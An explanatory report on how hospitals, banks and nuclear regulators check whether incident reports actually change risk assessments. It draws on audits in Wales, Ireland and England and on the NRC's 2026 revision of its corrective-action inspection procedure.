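| What nearly caused serious harm | A nurse caught a tenfold morphine dose for a child |
| Which actions are late | Two of 14 are over a month late, and the same manager is responsible for both |
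| Whether finished actions worked | Falls on one ward did not change after it installed bed alarms |
| How much the log misses | A check of patient records found 24 harm events, of which the log contained 8 |
| What the board must decide | Pay for a night pharmacist, or accept the risk until April |

The Basel Committee asks for similar content in banks: breaches of the limits the board has set, new risks, the causes of recent serious events, and relevant events elsewhere. It also warns that both too much and too little data make decisions harder.

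Under Action 1.11 of Australia's national standards, a health service must give its governing body timely feedback on the analysis of incidents and enter the risks this analysis reveals into its risk management system. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care advises giving the board full information on every serious incident and a summary of the rest, along with the actions taken and how long they took to complete. It also tells services to audit their incident systems periodically.

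Much of the evidence the Commission suggests for meeting the requirement consists of policies, forms, training material and committee minutes. A hospital could produce all of these without changing any of its risk ratings. The Commission's list also includes improvements that the hospital has carried out and evaluated, which would be much better evidence.

The boards that Gelderen et al. (2017) studied found internal audits useful for changing hospital policy and monitoring improvement. But they complained that audits were infrequent and that the written reports left out "soft signals", such as an unsafe culture, which auditors can pick up in interviews and site visits. A board may therefore learn more by questioning the auditors in person.

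### Tracing reports forward

The auditor starts with the complete log and picks reports at random, including near misses, low scores and reports that are still open. For each report, the auditor looks for:

1. the register entry for that risk, or a written reason why it doesn't need one
2. the control that failed or held
3. a decision about the rating, with a name and a date
4. the action, if there was one, and evidence that somebody completed it.

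A written decision to leave the rating unchanged also passes, and one decision can cover a group of similar reports, such as the nine missed doses.

The auditor should note where each trace stops. If most reports have no register entry, nobody is connecting the log to the register. If most have a decision but no completed action, managers probably lack time or money, which a better form won't fix.

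The number of reports to check depends on how common a fault the auditor wants to be able to find. In a large log, the chance that a random sample contains no unlinked reports is

(1 − share unlinked)^(sample size).

If 10% of reports are unlinked, a sample of 25 has a 7% chance (0.9^25) of containing none of them. An auditor would need to sample 29 reports to bring that chance below 5%.

| Share of reports that are unlinked | Chance that a sample of 25 contains none | Sample needed to bring the chance below 5% |
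|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% | 14 |
| 10% | 7% | 29 |
| 5% | 28% | 59 |
| 1% | 78% | 299 |

If all 29 reports in a sample are linked, that is good evidence only that fewer than about one in ten of all reports are unlinked. It also provides little evidence about any single department. If a sample of 25 reports comes equally from five departments, and one department leaves 10% of its reports unlinked, there is a 59% chance that all five of its sampled reports will be linked.

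Auditors often add reports they already suspect, such as near misses with a high potential for harm, to a random sample. This is a good way to find problems, but they should exclude those added reports when they estimate how common unlinked reports are.

### Tracing top risks back

Tracing incidents forward from the log to the risk register can reveal risks missing from the register. It is less useful for checking whether an existing rating reflects all the relevant incidents, so the auditor also picks the highest risks in the register and traces them back to the log.

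Suppose one entry is "oxygen runs out while staff move a patient". The manager has rated the risk "rare" and rated the control, a porter's check of the cylinder, "effective". The auditor ignores any report numbers in the entry and searches the log for words such as "oxygen" and "cylinder". The search finds six near misses in a year, some filed under "equipment" and others under "transport". Each time, a nurse noticed the gauge reading that the porter had missed. The manager should lower the rating of the porter's check, and either raise the likelihood or explain why it can stay at "rare".

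If the search finds nothing, either the control works or staff aren't reporting its failures. The auditor can find out which by reading the gauges on 20 cylinders as they leave the wards.

Incidents can also help auditors decide what to audit. To prepare the *Healthcare Audit Plan 2020* (2020), auditors at Ireland's national health service, the Health Service Executive, used an analysis of serious incident reviews from 2018. They had the analysis only because a team member happened to have written it before joining. They also asked senior safety staff to suggest themes and compared these with the risk registers. A theme that staff raise but the registers lack deserves particular attention, since it may be a risk that nobody is managing.

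### Testing whether closed actions worked

Closing an action means only that someone marked it as finished. Six months or a year later, an auditor should check whether the change is still in place and whether it had the intended effect.

In the missed-dose case, the chief pharmacist closes the action after adding the missing drugs to the emergency cupboard. The auditor opens the cupboard on several nights and finds them all there. Reports of missed doses have also fallen, from nine a quarter to two. But the electronic drug charts show that patients missed almost as many doses in the quarter after the change (18) as in the quarter before it (20). Perhaps the nurses don't know about the new stock, and have stopped filing reports because they think someone has fixed the problem.

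The City of Edinburgh Council's *Annual Validation Review* (2026) reports a test of this kind, though of council services rather than hospitals. Auditors rechecked 21 of the 261 actions that managers had completed in 2024. Four (19%, which the report misprints as 10%) had not lasted or were not working properly. One department had stopped overseeing complaints properly when long-term sickness led managers to overlook the work.

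Two of the four had been doubtful from the start. Auditors had closed an action on asbestos records after managers said the work was on track, but two years later some old records were still outside the new system. They had closed another, on health checks for lorry drivers, before the council had hired any new drivers to test it on. The auditors had marked both for a later check, so the sample was not purely random and may overstate the failure rate. Even a random sample of 21 would leave a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5% to 42%.

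### What auditors found in Wales and Ireland

In Wales, NHS organisations called health boards run hospitals and other services, and a shared NHS service audits them. NHS Wales Audit and Assurance Services' *Patient Safety Incident Management* (2024) examined how Cardiff and Vale University Health Board identified, investigated and learned from incidents. The auditors traced 25 incidents from three areas: medicine, adult mental health, and primary and community care. Five were serious enough for national reporting from the start, and staff reclassified another during the audit. The other 19 had these problems:

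| Finding | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The manager's review began more than 12 working days after the report | 10 of 19; the slowest took over 11 months to start |
| The lessons required an action plan, but neither computer system contained one | 3 of 19 |
| Staff took seven months to report the incident | 1 of 19 |
| Closing the incident took nearly 120 working days after the investigation | 1 of 19 |

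The auditors gave an overall rating of "reasonable", the second-highest of four levels. They gave the top rating, "substantial", for reporting to committees and for action plans and shared learning. They counted the three missing plans against a different objective. They did not state how many of the 19 incidents needed a plan, so the failure rate among those that did could be much higher than 3 in 19.

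Even where a plan existed, it could be hard to find, because Cardiff kept incidents and action plans in separate, unlinked systems. The auditors recommended adding cross-references. They did not test the risk register, so they couldn't tell whether any of the 25 incidents had changed a rating. They also sampled only closed incidents, which excluded those in the backlog.

Cardiff had 8,236 open incidents in January 2024, of which 2,398 were more than 90 days old. Managers promised to cut the older group by 60% by the end of 2024. According to the list of unfinished audit actions published by Cardiff and Vale University Health Board (2026), the older group had fallen by only 15% by September 2025. The safety team offered individual help sessions, but most managers who came had few or no open incidents. The action was still overdue in September 2026.

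A later audit also casts doubt on the top rating for reporting to committees. The chair and chief executive requested the audit after an internal review found poor leadership and weak oversight in the operating theatres. Cardiff and Vale University Health Board's *Quality and Safety Governance* (2026) found that in 2024/25 the medical division sent six sets of safety minutes to the board's quality committee and the surgical division sent none, though both sent an annual report. Surgical departments had reported to their own division, but it did not pass the minutes on. The 2024 audit had not sampled incidents from surgery, and the problem may have started or worsened afterwards.

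In July 2025 the Welsh government raised its oversight of Cardiff's health board to one step below special measures (BBC, *Health board placed just below special measures*). The overall internal audit opinion for 2025/26 was still "reasonable" (Virgill, 2026, *Head of Internal Audit Opinion & Annual Report 2025/26*). That opinion covers much more than patient safety, so a board should read the findings as well as the rating.

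Swansea Bay University Health Board's *Management of Nationally Reportable Incidents* (2026), an audit at another Welsh health board, also gave a "reasonable" rating. The auditors asked for the action plans for a sample of 10 serious incidents, but could not match the plans that managers supplied to those incidents. Across the organisation, 26 of the 30 open cases were overdue. The board's earlier audit, *Risk Management* (2025), had examined the risk register separately. If auditors test the incident log and the risk register in separate audits, both can pass even though nobody has connected them.

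The Irish case concerns staff and workplace safety rather than patient safety. A November 2025 internal audit examined the national team that oversees health and safety for the Health Service Executive. In 2024 the team's two audit programmes carried out 174 audits, which produced more than 2,000 improvement plans. The Journal's *'Serious incidents or injuries' risk due to issues in HSE's internal health* reports that the service had no central system for tracking these plans, so it could not tell how many corrective actions staff had completed. The auditors rated this a high risk. They gave a medium rating to the lack of a management review, which was due by the end of 2016. The team also had no approved mandate.

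A spokesperson replied that the number of audits and plans showed a "proactive approach" and that the service was improving its tracking. But until the service can show which plans staff completed, the number measures only how many problems the auditors found.

### How banks compare losses with managers' ratings

Banks keep logs of operational losses, which come from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. A typical entry records when the event happened, when staff discovered it, when it entered the accounts and how much it cost. Many logs also include near misses. Managers separately rate each risk before and after controls, and how well the controls work.

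The Basel Committee suggests comparing these ratings with the frequency and size of actual losses. Suppose the managers of a payments department rate their controls as effective and expect one large payment to go to the wrong account every five years, but the loss log contains four from the past two years. If their estimate were right, the chance of four or more in two years would be less than one in 1,000. The risk team should ask the managers to revise the estimate and find out which control is failing.

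If the managers rate their controls as weak but the log shows no losses, they may be cautious or lucky, or staff may not be recording losses. Because a bank's own log provides little information about very rare events, the Committee also recommends using data on losses at other banks and working through severe scenarios.

A hospital can make the same comparison without putting a price on harm, by checking every control rated "effective" against reports of it failing. Banks have an advantage because a lost payment usually leaves a trace in the accounts even if nobody reports it, while a near miss on a ward may leave none.

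The Basel Committee's principles are guidance, and banks have not always followed them. A 2014 review found that banks had not adequately put several of them into practice, according to *Revisions to the principles for the sound management of operational risk* (2020). The Committee thought banks needed more guidance in areas including managers' assessments of their own risks and controls.

### How audits mislead

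Auditors can easily check whether staff filled in a form, but that doesn't show whether anyone did the work. For Swansea Bay University Health Board's *Learning from Incidents and Concerns* (2025), auditors asked for the action plans for 11 incidents and received two. Neither plan came with evidence that anyone had monitored it. For some of the other incidents, staff had recorded what they did elsewhere in the file. Whether or not a plan exists, auditors would learn more reliably whether the work was done by visiting the ward and testing the control. HSSIB's *Culture follows structure* recommends checking "honestly, not to produce comfort" that controls work.

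Counting closed items is also risky, especially when there is a target, because managers can meet the target by closing the easy ones. Cardiff's total backlog fell by 28% between January 2024 and September 2025, almost twice as fast as the number of incidents open for more than 90 days. A board that saw only the total would have missed the slower fall in older incidents. Cardiff's figures also don't show whether the closed incidents led to any changes.

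An auditor who samples the incident log misses harm events that staff didn't report, and this is the hardest problem to notice. If a hospital's log captures 35% of harm events, the rate the US Inspector General found in the 2018 sample, and 90% of those reports are linked to the risk register, only about 32% of harm events can influence the register. The auditor will see that 90% of reports are linked, but to find the unreported events, the auditor has to start from patient records, as the Inspector General did.

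## How nuclear inspectors use a plant's own problem reports

US nuclear inspectors test a plant's records much as internal auditors do, but they work for the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and have legal powers. According to *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), the NRC intends to keep at least two of them, called resident inspectors, at every operating power plant. They can't check every pump and procedure, so the NRC relies on the operator to find and fix most problems through the plant's corrective action programme.

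The NRC also relies on that programme after its own inspectors find a violation. It normally closes a lower-level violation once the operator has entered it in the programme, without checking the final repair. NRC's *Technical Basis for Inspection Program* (2024) explains that inspectors have to examine the programme because this policy depends on confidence in it. If a plant's programme works badly, violations that the NRC has closed may not have been fixed.

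The NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution* (2011) says the oversight system also assumes that a weak programme will eventually lead to faults that inspections or performance figures reveal. The NRC inspects the programme itself in the hope of finding the weakness before those faults appear.

### The four reviews in Procedure 71152

Inspection Procedure 71152 sets out how inspectors use a plant's own problem reports. The version in force since 1 September 2026, NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), contains four kinds of review.

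The first is part of routine inspection. When inspectors examine fire protection or maintenance, for example, they spend 10% to 15% of their time on the plant's own problem reports about that area. They compare the problems they have found with the ones staff have reported, which gives a small check of the capture rate. An inspector who sees oil under a pump looks for a report of the leak. If there isn't one, staff either missed the leak or didn't think it worth reporting.

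Twice a year, inspectors look for trends in the problem reports and other records, such as lists of repeated repairs, overdue work and the workarounds operators use when equipment doesn't work properly. One warning sign is a series of decisions to use substandard equipment "as is". Each decision may be reasonable, but together they can show that staff have come to accept a fault.

Inspectors also choose seven to nine issues a year for in-depth follow-up, with a total budget of 90 to 110 hours, or about 12 hours per issue. They check whether the corrective action matches the seriousness of the problem.

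Every three years, a team of two inspectors spends a week at the plant. It judges whether staff report even small problems, whether they rank and analyse them properly, and whether the repairs work. For example, if managers postponed a repair, the team checks whether anyone assessed the risk of waiting. The team also uses the results of the other reviews done since its last visit.

For some issues, the team looks back at least five years for slow deterioration, such as pipe erosion or deposits of boric acid, a chemical in the cooling water of many reactors. The NRC added a regular review of long-standing problems in 2003, after the leaks at Davis-Besse.

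The team can report weaknesses too minor to count as formal findings. The NRC's *Guidance for Problem Identification and Resolution Inspection Reports* (2026) requires the team to give reasons for each conclusion and support criticism with examples.

### Choosing which reports to read

Nine issues a year is a small sample. If a plant mishandles one report in ten, nine reports picked at random will include none of the mishandled ones 39% of the time (0.9^9).

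Inspectors therefore choose which reports to examine based on risk. They use the NRC's risk model of the plant, the kind analysts use in precursor calculations, along with the operator's own risk analysis and maintenance records. In the invented plant with two emergency generators, one report of a slow-starting generator would matter more than 50 reports of broken office lights. Inspectors can also walk through an important system and compare its condition with what staff have reported.

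A sample chosen this way can't show what share of all reports the plant handles well. It may also miss dangers that the risk model omits. The NRC partly makes up for these omissions by asking inspectors to cover radiation protection, emergency planning and security as well as the reactor.

Inspectors also look for missing reports. The NRC tells them that a lack of reported problems in one part of the organisation may mean that staff there set the threshold for reporting too high. Suppose a maintenance department usually files five reports a month and then files none. If its reports arrive independently, this would happen by chance in fewer than 1% of months. The department may have had less work, or a new supervisor may be discouraging reports.

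Interviews can help distinguish these explanations. The NRC's suggested questions include whether a supervisor must approve a report before it enters the system, whether staff hear what happened to their reports, and whether they think reporting is worth the time. Inspectors can also look at how many concerns workers have taken directly to the NRC. A sudden rise to twice the industry average, for example, suggests workers may have stopped trusting the plant's own system.

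### How the NRC cut the team inspection

The NRC revised the procedure in May 2026 and again in September. This table compares the September version with the one in force before both revisions, NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2023):

| | 2023 version | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of routine inspection time | 10–15% | 10–15% |
| Trend reviews | Two a year, 16–24 hours | Two a year, 20–24 hours |
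| In-depth follow-up | 4–8 issues a year, 61–87 hours depending on the number of reactors | 7–9 issues a year, 90–110 hours |
| Team inspection | Every two years, 212–288 hours | Every three years, 64–81 hours |
| Team size | Four | Two |
| What the team examines | Corrective action programme, lessons from other plants, the plant's own audits, and whether staff feel free to raise concerns | Corrective action programme |

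Using the middle of each range, the team inspection has fallen from 125 hours a year to about 24:

250 / 2 = 125 hours a year

72.5 / 3 = 24 hours a year.

Follow-up at a plant with two reactors has risen from 74 to 100 hours a year. The extra 26 hours replace about a quarter of the time lost from the team inspection.

In 2019, NRC staff proposed holding this inspection every three years instead of every two, but later withdrew the proposal. By 2022 they had found no data for or against the change and recommended keeping the two-year interval. Hanson (2022) agreed in *Chair Hanson’s Comments on SECY-22-0087*, pointing out that Procedure 71152 produced more findings than any other routine procedure. In *Commissioner Baran’s Comments on SECY-22-0087*, Baran (2023) also opposed an earlier plan to cut the inspection from 250 to 180 hours, because the staff had made no safety case for it.

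In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which required the NRC to make its inspections more efficient, and in 2025 the president ordered it to reduce unnecessary burdens on plants. King then proposed ending the regular team inspection. The NRC would send a team only if it had concerns about a particular plant, and resident inspectors would take over the rest of the work.

King relied mainly on ten years of results. Procedure 71152 produced 972 findings in that time, but only 12 were White, the second-lowest of the four risk grades, and the team inspection found none of those 12. King also argued that plants had become safer since 2000. Precursors and unplanned reactor shutdowns had both fallen, and the yearly number of findings above the lowest grade had been about 70% lower since 2015 than in 2000–2014. Changes in how the NRC graded security findings caused some of the drop in findings.

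These trends show that plants improved while the NRC was inspecting them at close to the old level, but not whether they would stay as safe with much less inspection. *Commissioner Crowell’s Comments on SECY-26-0014* also disputed King's claim that inspection hours had changed little since 2000. They had peaked at about 2,400 a year per site between 2007 and 2012, compared with about 2,000 before the cuts.

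Crowell thought that counting White findings misrepresented the purpose of the team inspection, which is to judge whether the whole programme works. If a team spots a weak programme early enough, the serious fault that would have led to a White finding may never occur. That is a good objection to King's use of the figures, but it doesn't prove that the inspections prevented any serious faults.

Wright valued the fresh perspective of a team from outside the plant (*Commissioner Wright’s Comments on SECY-26-0014*). He had long favoured a three-year interval and criticised the staff in 2023 for dropping the idea. Weaver agreed that safer plants needed less oversight, but also wanted to keep the team (*Commissioner Weaver’s Comments on SECY-26-0014*). Marzano feared that the NRC would lose its ability to spot early signs of decline (*Commissioner Marzano’s Vote on SECY-26-0014*, 2026).

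According to *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), the Commission decided to keep the team inspection but hold it every three years, with two inspectors instead of four and a narrower scope. It chose this from a list of options in the NRC's *Other Options Considered for the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program Revision*. Some of the alternatives would have kept all four inspectors.

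The decision did not set the number of inspection hours. *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, by Obadina and Siwy, shows that the staff first budgeted 105 to 121 hours. In September they cut this by more than a third, to 64 to 81 hours. The only reason given in the procedure's revision history is that the inspection now takes one week.

The wider cuts may also be larger than the published figure. Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026) reports a 38% reduction in inspection hours, which NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said would "right-size our oversight program". NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* gives the same figure. But 38% comes from King's proposal, in which a typical site's hours fell from 2,018 to 1,245 a year. The Commission then cut engineering inspections by a further 117 hours a year and added back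 only 35 by keeping the team inspection. If the other figures in the proposal hold, the reduction is about 42%.

The NRC plans to review the effects by December 2028. Marzano wanted a second review in December 2029, after every plant had received a team inspection under the new schedule. The Commission did not adopt that date, so the 2028 review may have results from only some plants.

### How a finding leads to more inspection

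When inspectors find that an operator has fallen short of a requirement or standard, they decide whether the problem is "more than minor". If so, it becomes a finding, which the NRC grades Green, White, Yellow or Red. For faults that affect the reactor, the grade usually depends on how much they raise the probability of core damage. The invented plant's 94-day generator fault raised that probability by 2.6 in a million, so it would be White if the operator had caused it through poor maintenance.

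The NRC combines these grades with performance figures, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, in a table called the Action Matrix. Plants in the first column get only the standard inspections. Plants with worse results move to a higher column and get additional ones:

| Column | NRC's description | What the extra inspection adds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Regulatory response | Inspectors check the operator's analysis of the causes and its corrective actions |
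| 3 | Degraded performance | A team also checks independently whether the same fault or cause exists elsewhere in the plant |
| 4 | Multiple or repetitive degraded cornerstone (a "cornerstone" is one of seven areas of safety and security) | The NRC carries out its broadest extra inspection, which covers the plant's programmes and safety culture |

If the operator hasn't finished its main corrective actions by the end of an extra inspection in column 2 or 3, inspectors have to follow them up later.

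In May 2026 the NRC revised the criteria for entering columns 2 to 4 and changed how it counts White findings when the plant identified the problem itself, according to its *Change Notice 26-022* (2026). Inspectors must now review the operator's response to each such finding in depth. If the new treatment is more lenient, it could encourage operators to look for serious problems, as long as inspectors make sure the repairs happen.

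The Commission also raised the threshold for a finding, so most problems must now have had an actual effect to qualify. For example, if wear reduces the flow from an emergency pump but the pump could still cool the reactor, the loss of safety margin would count as minor. The problem would be a finding if the pump could no longer cool the reactor.

King argued that this would make inspectors' decisions more consistent and let them concentrate on serious problems. Operators must still correct minor ones. But near misses get less attention under the new threshold, as they do when a hospital scores incidents by the harm that occurred.

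Crowell warned that an unknown share of the problems once listed in public inspection reports would now appear only in the plant's own programme. That would give outside inspectors more reason to examine the programme, just as the NRC was reducing the time they spend on it. Marzano asked the staff to include enough information in public reports for later inspectors to check how operators had resolved these problems.

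### The research reactor at NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a research reactor in Gaithersburg, Maryland. In February 2021, operators restarted it after refuelling without realising that one fuel element was not properly latched. The element moved out of position, overheated and partly melted. Radiation monitors detected the release and the reactor shut down. Public exposure stayed well below legal limits.

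After investigating, NIST blamed weak training, incomplete procedures and poor management of refuelling. The NRC also judged the reactor's corrective action programme ineffective. Such a programme should lead staff to report problems like training gaps or unclear instructions while they are still small, and make sure somebody fixes them.

The NRC's routine power plant inspections under Procedure 71152 do not cover research reactors, which are much smaller and get less inspection. So no inspection team made a regular visit of this kind to test the programme before the accident. No one can know whether such a visit would have found the weakness in time.

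In August 2022 the NRC issued a confirmatory order, a legally binding set of commitments that NIST had agreed to. The order required NIST to rebuild its corrective action programme, among other changes. The NRC allowed the reactor to restart in March 2023. The case shows that a regulator can force an organisation to repair its reporting system, but the NRC did so only after fuel had melted.

### Should inspectors read staff reports?

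An inspector who can read every report can check whether staff recorded a known fault, whether managers gave it the right priority and whether the repair worked. Without access, the inspector has to rely on the operator's summary. But staff who know that an inspector will read their reports may write less or deal with a problem informally, and managers may discourage reports that could lead to a finding.

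The NRC tries to limit this effect. An operator that records and fixes a lower-level violation usually gets no penalty for it. Raising the threshold for findings may reduce the fear further, because a small reported problem is now less likely to become a public finding. Inspectors who read concerns that staff have raised confidentially may discuss them only with people who are authorised to see them and need to know.

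Staff may not report problems because they fear penalties. The NRC warns that they may also stay silent because a report would add to a heavy workload, or because managers failed to fix earlier problems.

Inspectors can find out about such reluctance by interviewing staff. The 2023 version required the team to look into this, but since 2026 it has been an optional subject for the yearly follow-up. Baran had called the old inspection the only routine one that examined a plant's safety culture. King expected resident inspectors to keep watching for problems, but staff may speak less freely to an inspector whom their managers see every day.

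Denmark provides some evidence that protection increases reporting. In 2001 a law there made air traffic controllers' and pilots' reports confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment. Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, received 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the year after. However, the same law made it an offence not to report, so the protection may explain only part of the increase.

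### Three ways to protect people who report

US nuclear law mainly protects the jobs of workers who raise safety concerns. Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act bans employers from punishing these workers, who can complain to the Department of Labor if they are punished. The NRC can also fine the employer. The law does not give workers immunity for their own violations.

EU aviation law goes further. Regulation 376/2014 bars employers from punishing staff on the basis of a report, whether they filed it or are named in it. It also generally bars governments from acting on unintentional violations they know about only from the report, although national criminal law still applies. The protection does not cover deliberate misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

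The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 mainly protects the reports and analyses that a hospital sends to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that studies them to improve care. Courts and regulators generally cannot obtain this material. The law also bans hospitals from punishing staff who report to such an organisation in good faith.

| | US nuclear power | EU aviation | US patient safety |
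|---|---|---|---|
| Can the employer punish someone for reporting? | No | No, except for serious misconduct | No, if they reported in good faith to a patient safety organisation or meant the report to go to one |
| Can the authorities act on what the report reveals? | Yes, but operators usually avoid a penalty for lower-level violations that they record and fix | Generally not, if the violation was unintentional and they know of it only from the report | Generally not on the protected report, but they can use other evidence |
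| Can regulators read the report? | Yes | Yes, if the law requires the organisation to pass it on; they may use it only for safety | Generally not |

A nuclear inspector can follow a report from the worker who filed it to the repaired pump, but a hospital inspector may have to work without the report or the hospital's analysis of it, relying instead on patients' records, interviews and any reports that other laws require. The patient-safety law may therefore make staff more willing to describe mistakes, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to check whether the hospital did anything about them.

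## What health regulators found when reports did not change risk assessments

Hospital inspectors in England and Ireland can compare incident reports with the risk register and the minutes of senior committees. They have found reports that never reached senior managers, and risks that managers had known about for years but not fixed. The rule for device manufacturers is more explicit, because the risk standard most of them follow requires them to reopen a risk assessment when reports suggest it is wrong.

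### What the two hospital regulators require

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) regulates health and social care in England. Hospitals must register with it, and it can prosecute anyone who provides regulated care without registering (Dzikiti, 2026, *First Witness Statement of Chris Dzikiti*, evidence to a public inquiry).

Regulations 12 and 17 matter most here. Regulation 12, on safe care and treatment, requires a hospital to assess the risks to patients and do what is reasonably practicable to reduce them. Regulation 17, on good governance, requires systems that monitor and reduce risks across the whole service. Neither mentions a risk register, so hospitals can choose their own paperwork. Under the CQC's *Governance, management and sustainability*, an NHS trust's structures should provide "robust assurance" that the trust is reducing its risks. The CQC can serve a warning notice under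 section 29A of the Health and Social Care Act 2008 if an NHS trust's care needs significant improvement.

The CQC also gives services one of four ratings, from "inadequate" to "outstanding", by combining inspectors' scores for a series of "quality statements" (Dzikiti, 2026, *Third Witness Statement of Chris Dzikiti*). One of the statements on safety, "learning culture", covers how a service handles incidents.

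Ireland's Health Information and Quality Authority (HIQA) inspects hospitals against national standards, under which they should identify, manage and report patient safety incidents. The rules on medical radiation are stricter. Regulations from 2018 require each provider to record and analyse events that caused, or could have caused, an accidental exposure, and to notify HIQA of significant ones. HIQA's *Ionising radiation facilities publication statement 26 February 2026* (2026) states that the events to be recorded include near misses, and that providers must analyse them for patterns.

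### Radiation safety at Cork University Hospital

HIQA's inspectors found that radiotherapy staff at Cork University Hospital did not agree on what counted as a potential incident, or on when to report one. According to Echo Live's *Hiqa inspectors highlight incident-reporting issues at CUH*, the hospital also sent many notifications to HIQA late, often because key staff were unavailable. The hospital's investigation reports lacked the detail to show that it had made similar incidents less likely.

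Radiation risks were supposed to reach the chief executive through three committees:

| Committee | What it was supposed to do | What inspectors found |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation safety committee | Discuss radiation protection and report upwards twice a year | It had met four times in 12 months, but its minutes left out key matters |
| Executive quality and safety committee | Consider those reports and report upwards every quarter | Its minutes did not mention the reports |
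| Executive management board, chaired by the chief executive | Receive the quarterly reports | It had received none in 12 months |

The inspectors did not think radiotherapy patients were poorly protected at the time, but they put this down mainly to the staff's commitment. Senior managers would have had little warning if those staff had left or become overworked.

The 2018 regulations require a system for analysing potential incidents and a clear allocation of responsibility for radiation protection. In response, the hospital promised to define "potential incident" in its procedure and train staff to use the definition. It also changed the committee's agenda and moved the committee under a different one, which sees the minutes of every meeting and reports to the management board monthly.

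A later inspection found a hazard that staff had known about for years. In the orthopaedic outpatient department, inspectors saw many blank radiology referral cards signed in advance. People with no authority to refer patients had filled in some of them. The signature is a control because it should mean that a qualified person has decided the patient needs the radiation. Echo Live's *CUH submits compliance plan amid HIQA concerns over radiological referrals* reports that staff had tried to end the practice and failed. HIQA demanded an urgent compliance plan. The hospital replied that only recognised referrers now made referrals, and HIQA accepted that this dealt with the risk.

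Weak corrective actions are common after medical radiation incidents in Ireland. HIQA's *Ionising Radiation Incident report for 2024* (2025) counted 145 notifications of significant events, 10.7% more than in 2023. Echo Live's *Patients overexposed to radiation from CT scans, X-rays and radiotherapy services* reports that the response to 57% of incidents included reminders, staff education or information. HIQA considered these measures unlikely to prevent the same errors, but it also produced a poster reminding staff to double-check basic details.

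The health service's own count of radiology incidents rose from 1,369 in 2024 to 1,664 in 2025. Its national radiation protection committee called the increase a sign of a strong safety culture (Lynch, 2026, *Increase in radiation safety incidents reported*). The committee may be right that staff are willing to report, since 855 of the 1,664 were near misses. But these counts don't show how many reports led a hospital to change a risk assessment.

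### Wrong harm scores in Blackpool

Maternity staff at Blackpool Victoria Hospital reported 1,640 incidents in 2023/24 and 1,933 the following year. Senior staff met daily to check the harm scores, but CQC's *Blackpool Victoria Hospital* (2025) found a bladder injury recorded as "no harm" and a uterine rupture, which can kill mother and baby, recorded as "minimal harm".

These scores affected what the board knew, because the maternity service's report to the board covered learning only from incidents rated as moderate harm or worse. The report would have left out a uterine rupture scored as minimal.

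The CQC also found that one ward had changed its visiting rules in December 2024 without assessing the risks. Partners could now stay overnight, and other visitors could come from 8am to 11pm. Midwives then reported disrupted medicine rounds and difficulty giving care because of the crowds. Each report was a reason to do the missing risk assessment. The extra visitors also made it more important to test security, but the service had not held a baby abduction drill for more than 12 months, although its policy required one every six months. It held one during the inspection.

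On the same ward, the number of incident reports fell from 554 to 413 in a year. The trust explained that it had changed the rule for reporting delays in breaking women's waters to start labour. The delays continued, but the incident log alone would have made the problem appear to be shrinking. The trust's own audit found that 21 women (27%) had waited more than 24 hours in March 2025. Eight women had no risk assessment, including three who had waited more than 48 hours.

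Across the service, 89 incidents had been open for between 60 and 492 days, and four of these incidents involved severe harm. National standards allow at most six months for an investigation or other learning response. Only 44% of staff surveyed in the division that includes maternity were confident that the organisation would deal with concerns about unsafe care.

Some reports did lead to action. After a run of similar incidents in fetal medicine, leaders commissioned an independent review. The CQC raised the service's safety rating from "inadequate" to "requires improvement", partly because of better staffing and triage.

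That rating gives little information about how the service uses reports. The CQC scored eight statements on safety, each out of 4, for a total of 18 out of 32 (56%). "Learning culture" scored 2. A score of 1 or 3 would have changed the total to 53% or 59%, still within the range for "requires improvement". A board that wants to know whether its reports are used therefore has to read the findings.

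### A recorded risk that waited for an incident

In June 2023, County Durham and Darlington NHS Foundation Trust recorded on its risk register that call bells, which staff use to summon help in an emergency, were missing from its operating theatres. The trust did not agree to pay for them until December 2024, 18 months later and after a serious incident. It installed them almost a year after that, according to the BBC News story *'Blame culture' and unsafe staff levels at NHS trust*.

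The CQC served two warning notices in late 2025. The first, in November, concerned University Hospital of North Durham and covered staffing, record keeping and the management of patient safety incidents (CQC, 2025). The second, in December, concerned the whole trust and covered governance, the management of identified risk, and learning from incidents and complaints (CQC, *County Durham and Darlington NHS Foundation Trust*).

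The CQC then cut its rating of the trust's leadership from "good" to "inadequate". The bells had been on the register for more than two years while the "good" rating stood. Separate independent reviews of the trust's breast surgery service had found serious governance failings that led to avoidable harm, according to North East and North Cumbria ICB's *ICB's response to independent review of breast surgery at CDDFT*.

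County Durham and Darlington NHS Foundation Trust has since redesigned how it handles risk and set up an executive group to oversee it. It says it has completed 106 of the 119 actions that followed the notice on surgery, and that most of the rest involve training and communication.

The Humber Health Partnership, which runs two hospital trusts, commissioned a review of its governance. Patient Safety Learning reports that the reviewers found staff did not always escalate incidents properly and the trusts had been slow to deal with problems the CQC had already raised.

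### Missing controls in Nottingham and Bournemouth

The maternity service in Nottingham investigated reported incidents thoroughly, according to West Bridgford Wire's *CQC raises concerns over safety and staffing in Nottingham maternity services*. But in May 2025 the CQC found that the service had no proper system for checking identity bands when staff separated a mother and her baby. Inspectors also saw evidence that staff had once returned a baby to the wrong mother, according to the BBC News story *Under-fire maternity services still need to improve*. It is unclear whether this mix-up happened before the CQC found the checks lacking. If it did, a careful investigation had not led the service to introduce a proper system of identity checks, which was the obvious control.

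Some staff in Nottingham kept concerns to themselves because they expected no action, so even thorough investigations would have missed part of the problem. The CQC found three breaches of regulations, on security, staffing and management, according to Healthcare Management's *Maternity services at NUH again rated requires improvement*. The trust says it has created more ways for staff to give feedback and discuss what they have learned.

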